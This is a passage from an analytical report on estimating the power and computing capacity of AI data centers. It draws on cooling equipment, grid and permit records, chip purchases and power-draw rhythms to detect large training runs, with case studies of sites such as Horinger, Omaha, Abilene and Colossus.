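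None of this rules out a measurable effect at much larger sites. If a 210-megawatt site released all its heat within one 500-metre pixel, the heat would average 840 watts per square metre, not far below full sunshine. Most of it, however, would rise with the air instead of warming the ground. For now, the study is poor evidence that coarse thermal images can find AI data centers.

### Which signs would survive a change of hardware

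The cooling model does not include the type of chip. Epoch AI has applied it in the same way to Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs at Omaha and Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, and it would work equally well for a photonic machine with the same kind of cooling plant. How analysts initially recognise an AI site depends more on the hardware.

| Sign | What it depends on | New hardware with the same total power |
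|---|---|---|
| Total cooling capacity | Heat | Same |
| Equipment outside the building | Power per rack | Could be absent if racks draw much less |
| Chillers, towers or dry coolers | Coolant temperature, climate, water supply | Could change |
| Moving fans or vapor | Type of cooling and its load | Same if the cooling is the same |
| Warm surfaces | Heat, airflow, materials, sunlight | Similar if the cooling is the same |

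The Inner Mongolia estimate relied on an assumption about power density. The Huawei campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one has far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone from the estimate because powerful AI chips would need more cooling. This inference is sound for present-day chips, but it would fail for AI hardware that did the same work with a tenth of the power per rack.

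A site that spread the same power over more racks would still be conspicuous. The reference run's 174 megawatts of IT power would fill about 1,700 racks at 100 kilowatts each, or 17,000 at 10 kilowatts each. The larger number of racks would need a much larger building, which would still have to release all 210 megawatts of heat.

More efficient hardware could reduce both the total heat and the heat per rack. If each rack did as much computing as today's with a tenth of the power, the reference run would need a tenth of the cooling capacity, about 20 megawatts, which is less than a single Omaha tower provides. Each rack would draw about 10 kilowatts, which ordinary air conditioning could handle. An analyst would have less cooling equipment to count and less reason to connect it with AI.

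Hardware that tolerates warmer coolant can use dry coolers where today's hardware needs chillers, while hardware that must stay cold needs more refrigeration. In a superconducting computer, the refrigeration plant would produce most of the heat. An analyst could still get a fair estimate of the site's total power by counting cooling units, but dividing that total by the usual cooling overhead would greatly overstate the power used by the computing circuits.

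### Heat released below ground

All of these methods assume that the heat goes into the air above the site. Kim and colleagues studied a hypothetical nuclear reactor that would instead release its 10 to 30 megawatts of heat into groundwater that returns underground. Such a reactor would lack the usual steam plume or outflow of warm water. It could still warm the surface, shift the ground slightly, cause small earthquakes or alter the groundwater, but these effects might be faint and appear long after the reactor started. They concluded that confirming such a reactor could require inspectors on the ground.

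A 210-megawatt data center would release seven times as much heat as their largest reactor, which releases 30 megawatts. They calculated that cooling the reactor would take 62,000 cubic metres of water a day if the water warms by 10 °C. The data center would need about 430,000 cubic metres a day, or five every second. A reactor can use less water by heating it much more, up to 90 °C in one of their cases, but computer chips have to stay cooler than that.

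## Grid connections, permits and construction

All the heat a site releases comes from the power it draws, and a developer starts arranging that power long before there is any heat to photograph. A 210-megawatt supply usually requires an application to the local utility, engineering studies, a new substation, and permits for any generators. The records from this process can give an outsider a power figure before construction starts, though many describe sites that will never be built.

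### What a large load needs before it can run

A developer begins with an interconnection request, which states where the site is, how much power it will need and when. The utility then studies whether its lines and transformers can carry the extra load, and what it must build if they can't. High-voltage lines end at a substation on or near the site, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

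The load size at which connecting to the grid becomes a formal process depends on the region. Texas has some of the clearest rules. In a presentation to state regulators, its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2026), defines a large load as 75 megawatts or more and a medium load as at least 25 but less than 75.

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along. In June 2026 it switched to studying all eligible projects in a batch, according to its public summary of the new rules (ERCOT 2026). ERCOT's chief executive said in a presentation, *ERCOT Update* (Vegas 2026), that each project in the first batch will receive an allocation in megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. Developers must then post financial security and prove that they control the land. Medium loads skip the batch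 study and connect through their local utility. In April 2026 ERCOT's list included 157 medium data centers and cryptocurrency mines, averaging 56 megawatts each.

In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting for a grid connection. ERCOT has stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more while it checks them. Developers have to declare, among other things, that they have a building contractor, a customer for the power, and orders for equipment that takes at least 18 months to deliver. ERCOT may also inspect sites due to start before April 2027. It plans to file its report on December 10, 2026.

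Outside Texas, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the regional grid operators. In October 2025 it took up a proposal for national rules on loads above 20 megawatts. On June 18, 2026, instead of issuing a broad final rule, it gave six regional operators 60 days to justify or reform their own rules, according to *Large Load Development* by Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. Thresholds can therefore still differ between regions.

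The European Union has a much lower reporting threshold. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. The EU's database makes the figures public only as totals for each country and for the Union.

Outsiders seem to have less evidence about sites in China. Epoch AI notes that the availability of permits varies greatly around the world, and that Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings with only the cables visible. It based its power estimate for the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia on the cooling equipment.

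| Rule | Where it starts | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT medium load | 25 MW | Totals for Texas |
| ERCOT large load | 75 MW | Totals for Texas, by stage of approval |
| US Clean Air Act, Title V | 100 tons of pollutants a year | Permit for each site |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 0.5 MW of IT power | Totals by country |

LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial dataset, explains that ERCOT's rules allow it to publish its interconnection queue only as combined megawatts. A regulator with access to the individual requests could find a 210-megawatt site, but an outside analyst needs another record that names the site.

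### Turning a record into megawatts

In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Epoch AI reports that plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. If each supplied 2.5 megawatts, together they could support a load of about 600 megawatts.

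Developers often install enough backup capacity to cover a site's peak demand, but some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy of its weights after an outage. A small number of generators is therefore weak evidence that a site is small.

Diesel is rarely practical for main power. Title V of the Clean Air Act imposes major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. Developers who want their own main supply mostly use natural gas turbines, which also need an air permit. Utility Dive reports that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though they may still have to register with the state's utility commission. Investigators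 would find no interconnection request for such a site, but they could look for the power station next to it.

Almost every kind of record exists for Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI trains and runs models. Its developer, Crusoe, planned to start with on-site gas turbines and add grid power later. An analyst can estimate the site's power by adding up the rated capacities of its substations and turbines.

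Crusoe gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report. A building's power demand is simple to calculate from its number of chips. For example, a building with 50,000 GPUs in GB200 racks would need about 105 megawatts of IT power at 2,090 watts per GPU. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole building would need 146 megawatts.

Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power each building would draw, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. At that figure, eight buildings would draw 1,176 megawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts Crusoe planned for the campus. The highest estimate would give 1,520 megawatts. The reference run would occupy about one and a half of these buildings.

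Agreement among estimates is weaker evidence if several of them rely on the same company plan. Epoch AI considers permits one of the best sources on future construction, but plans change. Crusoe, for instance, cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Cooling units visible in a recent image are better evidence of what has already been built, although they give a rougher estimate.

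### Why requests exceed real demand

Large loads waiting to connect in Texas grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By late July 2026, the requests in Vegas's presentation totaled nearly 500 gigawatts. ERCOT's record for total demand is 85.5 gigawatts. About 90% of the requested load is for data centers.

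Most of this requested capacity will not exist any time soon. Vegas lists 274 gigawatts of requests without a study that would qualify them for the first batch, and only about 205 gigawatts that were provisionally eligible. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company only had to fill out an information form to enter the queue. A developer that hasn't chosen a site can also request power in several places and build in one. ERCOT now requires developers to disclose any "substantially similar" requests.

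LLI Radar attributes most of a March 2026 jump in the queue to 137 new requests totalling about 140 gigawatts, an average of roughly one gigawatt each. Only two sites in Epoch AI's database have that much IT power today. As of March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 gigawatts of large loads to switch on and had observed 3.9 gigawatts in operation. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the observed figure is the sum of each site's highest consumption to date, even if the peaks came at different times. A temporary drop in consumption therefore does not explain the gap.

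Even projects that go ahead tend to use less power than they requested. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025), a presentation on ERCOT's transmission planning, reports that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the load they had requested. ERCOT also found that only 55.4% of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025 among projects with a letter from a utility officer but no signed contract. For planning, ERCOT multiplied the two shares, so a 100-megawatt data center with only an officer letter counted as 27.6 megawatts. This may count some of the shortfall twice if the first share already includes late projects.

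A request is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate. If the 49.8% share still holds, a site that asked for 210 megawatts would draw about 105, and the reference run would take twice as long there. But the share comes from data centers that opened before the largest AI sites, which may fill up faster. ERCOT itself has little confidence in the raw numbers that utilities report. Those numbers led to a preliminary forecast of 368 gigawatts of peak demand in 2032, and ERCOT asked the state for permission to revise it in *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

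### What images added at Ajman and Memphis

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists compare records and announcements with images of the sites. The first covers a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 its developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on the 100-megawatt facility, which would have 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. A free Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before the announcement supports the claim that construction had started, because it shows the outline of the site and a dark line that later turned out to be a road.

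The next claim was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations were unfinished. In late August the steel was still only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end was exposed. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but under the ordinary meaning the announcement was at least four months early.

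Khazna had also promised to have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, about 26 months after the original announcement. The earlier date looked unrealistic from the images, and the later one is in line with normal construction times.

The images were more useful for estimating power at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where they show three substations. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published the capacity of two of them, 8 megawatts for a small existing one and 150 for a planned one. The third covers about as much ground as the 150-megawatt substation, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity. This matches the utility's May 2025 statement that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one, and would get another 150 from a substation under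 construction. The inference worked because the analyst could compare the third substation with one of known capacity on the same site. Substation area alone would be a poor guide, and a substation beside a data center may serve other customers.

The grid connection supplied only part of the power. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

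The turbines matter for estimates of computing capacity as well as for air pollution. At about 1,455 watts of IT power per H100, the site's 200,000 chips would need about 290 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, nearly twice what the grid was supplying in May 2025. An estimate based on the utility's figure would have missed about half of the site's computing capacity.

### From cleared land to a running site

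Construction follows a fairly regular order. Workers clear the land, lay out the data halls, pour foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and outer walls. Cooling equipment and substations follow, and then engineers test the site and bring it into service. Analysts can date the clearing and the roofs from free Sentinel-2 images. For a short time between the foundations and the roof, sharper images may show where the rows of racks will go, which helps analysts estimate how many racks the building will hold.

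Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation. Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene two years after construction began. Large campuses open in stages, so companies can train models in some buildings while still building others. The October 2025 image of Colossus shows what is probably construction storage beside a site that had been operating for more than a year.

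Some projects move faster than usual and others slower. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after others had told it to expect two years. It did so in a disused appliance factory. Converting an existing building skips most of the construction stages visible from above and leaves only the added power and cooling equipment to see. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, construction of the second phase paused in January 2025.

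A normal construction period of 18 to 30 months is still five to nine times as long as the 100-day reference run, which gives observers time to notice the site before it starts operating. But they need to know roughly where to look. Epoch AI identified Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading in the news that the company had data centers there. It searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land, then compared the buildings with an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centers from images without such a lead, because the buildings can look too generic.

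### The same records with different hardware

Grid operators and permit offices measure projects in megawatts and tons of pollutants, and builders measure them in square metres. A photonic machine that drew 210 megawatts would count as a large load in Texas and would need the same transformers and as much backup power as a GPU cluster drawing the same power.

In Texas, the dynamic model that developers of large loads must submit could give a clue to the hardware. It describes how the site's demand would respond to disturbances on the grid. Compressor motors and computer power supplies respond differently when the voltage dips, so a superconducting computer, which uses most of its power for refrigeration, might stand out to an engineer who saw its model. It is unclear how reliable this clue would be. ERCOT had reviewed 290 dynamic models by August 2026 and found only about 18% acceptable at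 first.

If new hardware reduces the power a run needs, all of these records become less distinctive. Suppose the reference run needed a tenth of the power, or 21 megawatts. The site would be too small for either of ERCOT's size classes. Full diesel backup would take 9 generators of 2.5 megawatts instead of 84, and they could run ten times as long before reaching the Title V limit. The site would still have a utility connection, a substation or large transformers, and probably an air permit, but so do many factories and hospitals. Using several sources makes an estimate for Abilene more reliable, but it would not compensate for the smaller site, because the sources all measure the same quantity, which would be ten times smaller.

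Floor area need not shrink in proportion to power. Khazna's design has about one kilowatt of capacity for each of the site's announced 100,000 square metres. If new hardware needed as many racks as today's but a tenth of the power in each, the building would be as large as before and its construction just as visible from above. The finished building would have much less electrical and cooling equipment around it. The Federation advises analysts that a building as large as a data hall, with only trucks and loading areas around its edges, is probably a warehouse. An efficient enough training site might have few trucks, but it would be much harder to tell from a warehouse than any of today's large AI data centers.

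## Estimating computing capacity when the chips are unknown

Analysts can estimate a site's power in megawatts from its cooling equipment, permits and grid records. To convert this to computing capacity, they have to multiply IT power by the hardware's efficiency in operations per second per watt, which nobody can see from outside. For most sites, they base the efficiency on an educated guess about which chips the owner has bought.

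### From purchases to a chip count

Epoch AI starts with the owner of the chips and the date the building opened. It estimates which AI chips the company was acquiring about three months earlier and assumes that those chips fill the building. A Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 gets Nvidia B200s, for example, while a Google building that opened in early 2026 gets a mix of two TPU generations. The number of chips is then

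number of chips = IT power / IT power per chip

where the power per chip includes its share of the server, the network and other IT equipment. Multiplying by the chip's peak speed, usually from a public data sheet, gives the site's capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Eagle Mountain site in Utah has 133 megawatts of IT power and assumes the chips are Nvidia B300s. Each B300 accounts for roughly 2,200 watts, so the site can power about 60,000 of them. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site's capacity is about 150,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

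The purchase figures come largely from company accounts. Nvidia attributes about half of its data-center revenue to its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much each buys. Epoch AI combines these figures and checks them against the customers' capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue from about 11% to 13%, because the lower share would have meant Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia hardware during an AI boom. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers.

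The conversion works well when the assumed chip type is correct. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, disclosed its power capacity and number of GPUs at the end of 2023 and 2024. Between those dates it added 290 megawatts and 197,000 GPUs, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all the new GPUs were H100s or the similar H200s, for which Epoch AI's method gives 1,454 watts, a difference of about 1%.

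Assuming the wrong chip type causes a much larger error. On November 6, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate for a Huawei campus at Wuhu fell from 97,000 H100e to 53,000, although its IT power barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. The earlier estimate was based on about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips. The new one includes only 23,000 of them, along with two other kinds of Ascend chip and 84,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

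### Three sites with different chips

The table below compares Eagle Mountain with Google's Omaha site and Horinger, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The last two rows use the reference run's 40% utilization. Facility power is calculated with a PUE of 1.2 at all three sites so that only the chips differ.

| | Huawei Horinger | Google Omaha | Meta Eagle Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ascend 910C and 910B | Several TPU generations | Nvidia B300 |
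| IT power (MW) | 170 | 237 | 133 |
| Capacity (H100e) | 81,000 | 199,000 | 151,000 |
| Operations per second per watt of IT power | 0.94 × 10^12 | 1.66 × 10^12 | 2.25 × 10^12 |
| Facility power for the reference run in 100 days (MW) | 370 | 210 | 155 |
| Time for the reference run on the whole site (days) | 181 | 74 | 96 |

Eagle Mountain has less IT power than Horinger but could finish the reference run in about half the time. Ranking the two by their cooling equipment would therefore put the slower site first.

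All three efficiencies are estimates, since Epoch AI had to infer the chips at each site. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia has some outside support. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's GB200 rack does 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI's figures for the GB200 rack and Horinger also differ by a factor of about 2.6.

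Estimated capacity per watt varies even for a single chip type. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another Inner Mongolia site with Ascend 910Cs at 123,000 H100e for 221 megawatts, which is 17% more capacity per watt than Horinger. The older 910B chips in Horinger's first building explain little of this gap, so most of it probably comes from Epoch AI modelling the two sites differently.

### Huawei Horinger

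Huawei's Horinger campus is a good test of how much outside observation can reveal, because Huawei both designs the chips and owns the site. Much of the estimate still depends on documents, however. Land clearing began in all three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Cottier and Bye used the dense cooling equipment in two of the zones and Huawei's own documents to conclude that much of the campus is for AI. The documents describe "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

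Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then used the images to date each building. In March 2026, for example, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but there was a crane overhead and no visible vapor, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully operational. By May, the fans were moving and cars were parked outside.

| Building | Main evidence for the date | In operation by | Total IT power (MW) | Total capacity (H100e) |
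|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving fans | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | Moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 87 | 41,000 |
| 5 | Moving fans | August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 | Local government notice of completion | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 | 104,000 |
| 6 | Construction times of similar buildings | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 | 141,000 |

The cooling equipment on Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 implies 286 megawatts of IT power, but the table lists only 216. The table's figure is lower because Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space in Huawei's buildings is occupied, the share reported for the wider Horinger New Area. The three buildings in operation would have about 224 megawatts and 107,000 H100e if their racks were full, instead of 170 and 81,000.

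Empty racks could matter even more at a new site. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site for Chinese chips but has switched on only part of it. The power capacity of such a site sets an upper limit on the number of chips, but the number installed may be far lower.

Cottier and Bye converted watts to chips at Horinger using estimates of Huawei's chip sales and the assumption that chips start work four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three operating buildings. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's disclosures. The chip count is at least compatible with supply, since Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026 and Horinger would hold about 11% of them.

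Without any of these documents, an analyst would have known only that there were three buildings with cooling for 224 megawatts. If the analyst had assumed full racks of Nvidia B300s, the estimate would have been about 255,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's.

Even with the documents, Cottier and Bye's estimate of Horinger's capacity is wide, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Completing the reference run in 100 days takes 146,000 H100e, so Horinger probably could not do it. They estimate that the campus has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The share is 5.5% using Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2, although Horinger has 14% as much IT power as Colossus 2.

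Horinger may be weaker still for training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the Ascend 910 as supporting 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers but lacking dedicated support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The H100e figure counts the chip's 8-bit integer speed, whereas most frontier training seems to use 8-bit floating-point numbers. If developers must train in 16-bit on these chips, and the 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed, as on the H100, the reference run would take about a year at Horinger.

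Newer chips will not necessarily raise the site's capacity per watt, either, so analysts cannot assume that efficiency improves every year. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, which Epoch AI expects to be from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, so its capacity per watt would be little more than half the site's present level.

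### How more efficient hardware leads to an underestimate

At Horinger, assuming the wrong chips would have made the site look more powerful than it is. Hardware that is more efficient than the analyst assumes causes the opposite error. Let M be the hardware's true efficiency divided by the assumed one. The IT power cancels out, so

true capacity / estimated capacity = M

Suppose a site has 174 megawatts of IT power, enough for the reference run on baseline hardware. An analyst could see the site and estimate its power exactly, but still misjudge its computing capacity. Assuming the baseline efficiency of 1.66 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, the analyst would estimate about 146,000 H100e. If the hardware is ten times as efficient, the site actually has 1.46 million H100e, nearly as much as Colossus 2, which has seven times the IT power. It could complete a run of 10^28 operations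 in 100 days.

Better images would not fix this, because they can reduce only the error in IT power, which is usually within a factor of 1.4 for estimates from cooling equipment. If M is 10, that error puts the true capacity between about 7 and 14 times the estimate, and removing it would still leave the estimate 10 times too low. Averaging over many sites would not help either if they all used the same unfamiliar hardware.

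Ordinary digital chips can already produce a gap this large over a few years. Epoch AI gives each of five actual or planned buildings at Google Omaha 79 megawatts of IT power, but very different capacities:

| Omaha building | In operation | Capacity added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
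| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

Someone who assumed that the fifth building held the same chips as the first would underestimate its computing capacity by a factor of ten. Epoch AI can account for the change in chips because it has a rough idea of when Google will deploy each TPU generation. The two projected capacities could be wrong.

This kind of correction works only for chips that analysts know about. Epoch AI's method assumes a building contains the most likely chips from its records, so it would assign the efficiency of a GPU or TPU to a machine built on a new substrate. For a regulator looking for undeclared training runs, an overestimate may lead to an unnecessary inquiry, but an underestimate could make a very large run appear to fall below the reporting threshold.

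### Evidence that could reveal the efficiency

Purchase records are the most developed alternative to watching the site. Even a company that designs its own chips usually pays another company to help make them. Epoch AI used disclosures by Google's chip partner Broadcom to estimate that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. If a company built a large data center but bought too few known chips to fill it, it would be worth investigating whether it might be using unknown ones, though the simpler explanation would be that some racks are empty.

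The records have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips totaling 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for all official Nvidia sales there since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. The records also aren't always independent of the power estimates. Epoch AI infers xAI's chip ownership from its analysis of the company's data centers, so those figures can't be used to check the power estimates for the same sites.

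Component supply can limit how many chips a company could have made. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed next to the processor in most AI chips, at 73 times Huawei's. Hardware that needed much less of this memory, as analog in-memory hardware might, would not face that limit.

Technical publications are more direct evidence, since a paper or data sheet may give a chip's speed, power and number format. But Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ from these specifications, and many developers publish nothing. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of the top models it examined.

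Outsiders can still set a lower limit on the hardware's efficiency if they can estimate the size of a published model's training run. Suppose a developer completes a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days, and its only known site has 17.4 megawatts of IT power. Even at 100% utilization, the hardware would have to perform 6.7 × 10^12 operations per joule, about four times the baseline's peak. Either the hardware is unusually efficient or the developer also used computers elsewhere.

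People who work on a project can correct errors that no image would expose. In April 2026, an industry expert familiar with Meta's Prometheus told Epoch AI that it had misidentified the buildings with 129,000 H100s and that a tent it had counted was not for AI. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million H100e to 1.0 million. That month, Oracle implied in a post that only 200 megawatts were running at Stargate Abilene, and Epoch AI moved its date for the site reaching 600 megawatts from April 1 to late May.

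An inspection could measure computing capacity most directly. For GPUs, an inspector could identify the model, count the racks and look up the speed. For unfamiliar hardware, the inspector would need to run a training task with a known number of operations and divide that number by the electricity used, including electricity for memory, lasers or refrigeration. The result would be the efficiency achieved in that test, which already reflects utilization and so should not also be multiplied by the 40% utilization rate. It would be a lower limit on the machine's efficiency, because the same machine might do better with other software.

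## Whether changes in power draw distinguish training from other work

Changes in a site's power from one second to the next can help distinguish training a model from answering users or mining bitcoin, because a large training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together. The site's total power does not show which of these its chips are doing.

### Why training has a rhythm

The chips in a training run must exchange results before each new step, so they alternate between computing and waiting. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU can draw close to its rated power while it computes and close to its idle power while it waits. All the GPUs in the run pause at once, so their drops in power add up. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for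 AI* contrasts this with traditional data centers, where computers work on separate tasks at different times and their changes in power draw mostly cancel out.

The frequency of the rhythm is one divided by the length of a step (*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, 2026), so a two-second step gives 0.5 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a large training job on H100 servers, in which most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the high-power part of each step can also contain a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz. The run pauses for longer when it saves a copy of its weights or a fault stops it.

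### Swings measured on the grid

The swings in power draw can range from tens of megawatts to more than 100, depending on the size of the cluster and how hard it is working. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this range from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability.

The best-documented case comes from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy. In July 2025 its operators noticed power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts after a line outage and suspected that the grid had become unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 megawatts, whose load had been rising and falling at 0.4 Hz since before the outage. About a year of records also showed swings at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and at 0.2 Hz for much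 of the time since. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

One would expect a series of training runs to produce a rhythm that holds for days and then changes, but Mishra and colleagues did not establish what the computers were doing. The same swing of 10–15% of capacity at the reference run's 210-megawatt site would be 21 to 32 megawatts. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a deeper drop of about 30% during each exchange, which would be about 50 of the reference run's 174 megawatts of IT power.

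Some oscillations from data centers are not caused by the computing. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 Hz that lasted about two hours. The facility's owner confirmed that it came from the input stage of the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that protect computers during outages (Cheerla, 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*).

### Serving users, mining and steelmaking

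Power draw at a site that answers users' questions should follow demand, which rises and falls over the day. This daily pattern would be weaker at a site that serves several continents or runs other jobs in its quiet hours. From second to second, serving is irregular because requests constantly join and leave the queue, so the chips have no common step to repeat. But a company that runs a model over a large batch of documents may send the same kind of work through all its chips in lockstep, and its power draw could then resemble that of training.

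Bitcoin mining should be steadier than either. Each machine guesses numbers without exchanging intermediate results with the others, so nothing in the work makes them pause together. But miners can switch off a whole site when electricity is expensive, and their equipment may disconnect when the grid voltage dips. Cheerla reports that ERCOT has analysed 32 events since January 2023 in which voltage dips affected computing loads of 100 megawatts or more, and that 28 involved cryptocurrency mining. A sudden drop in load is therefore poor evidence of AI. Even at an AI site, a pause in the work and a switch to backup power can look identical from the grid.

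Heavy industry can also produce fast swings in power draw. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes an official at Texas RE who compared AI data centers to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps". The regular repetition of training steps is more distinctive than the size or speed of the swings.

### What a single GPU reveals

Several studies have tried to identify what a single GPU is doing from the power it draws. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, recorded traces of training and inference for Llama and Qwen language models, and of training for BERT, an older language model, and ResNet-50, an image classifier. The test program learned only from traces of Llama training. It rated Qwen training as similar to Llama training, and inference and ResNet-50 training as less similar, with BERT training near the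 boundary. The similarity between Llama and Qwen training suggests that the program had learned something general about training language models.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the GPU updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor is less active than in the rest of the training cycle.

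A classifier can also use the GPU's own counters, which report temperature, memory use and data traffic as well as power. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models and reached 98.2% accuracy. The result is less useful for an outside observer, who has no access to these counters. Accuracy also depended on the hardware. A classifier trained on readings from one data-center GPU was more than 90% accurate on another, but classifiers trained on readings from consumer GPUs were often less than 50% accurate on data-center ones.

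Another approach is to learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and only 0.6% of those in which the model was generating text. It also flagged almost all undeclared non-AI work, so an alarm indicates that the work differs from what was declared, but not that it is training. Recordings of the declared work need to cover several days, because a monitor based on a few minutes from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

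### Why the result does not carry over to the fence

These accuracy figures do not apply to a meter at the edge of a site. The probe on a GPU cable records details that last a few milliseconds or less, whereas a practical site meter takes about ten readings a second. Power supplies between the chips and the meter also smooth out the fastest changes. According to Cheerla, they prevent a whole facility's load from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds.

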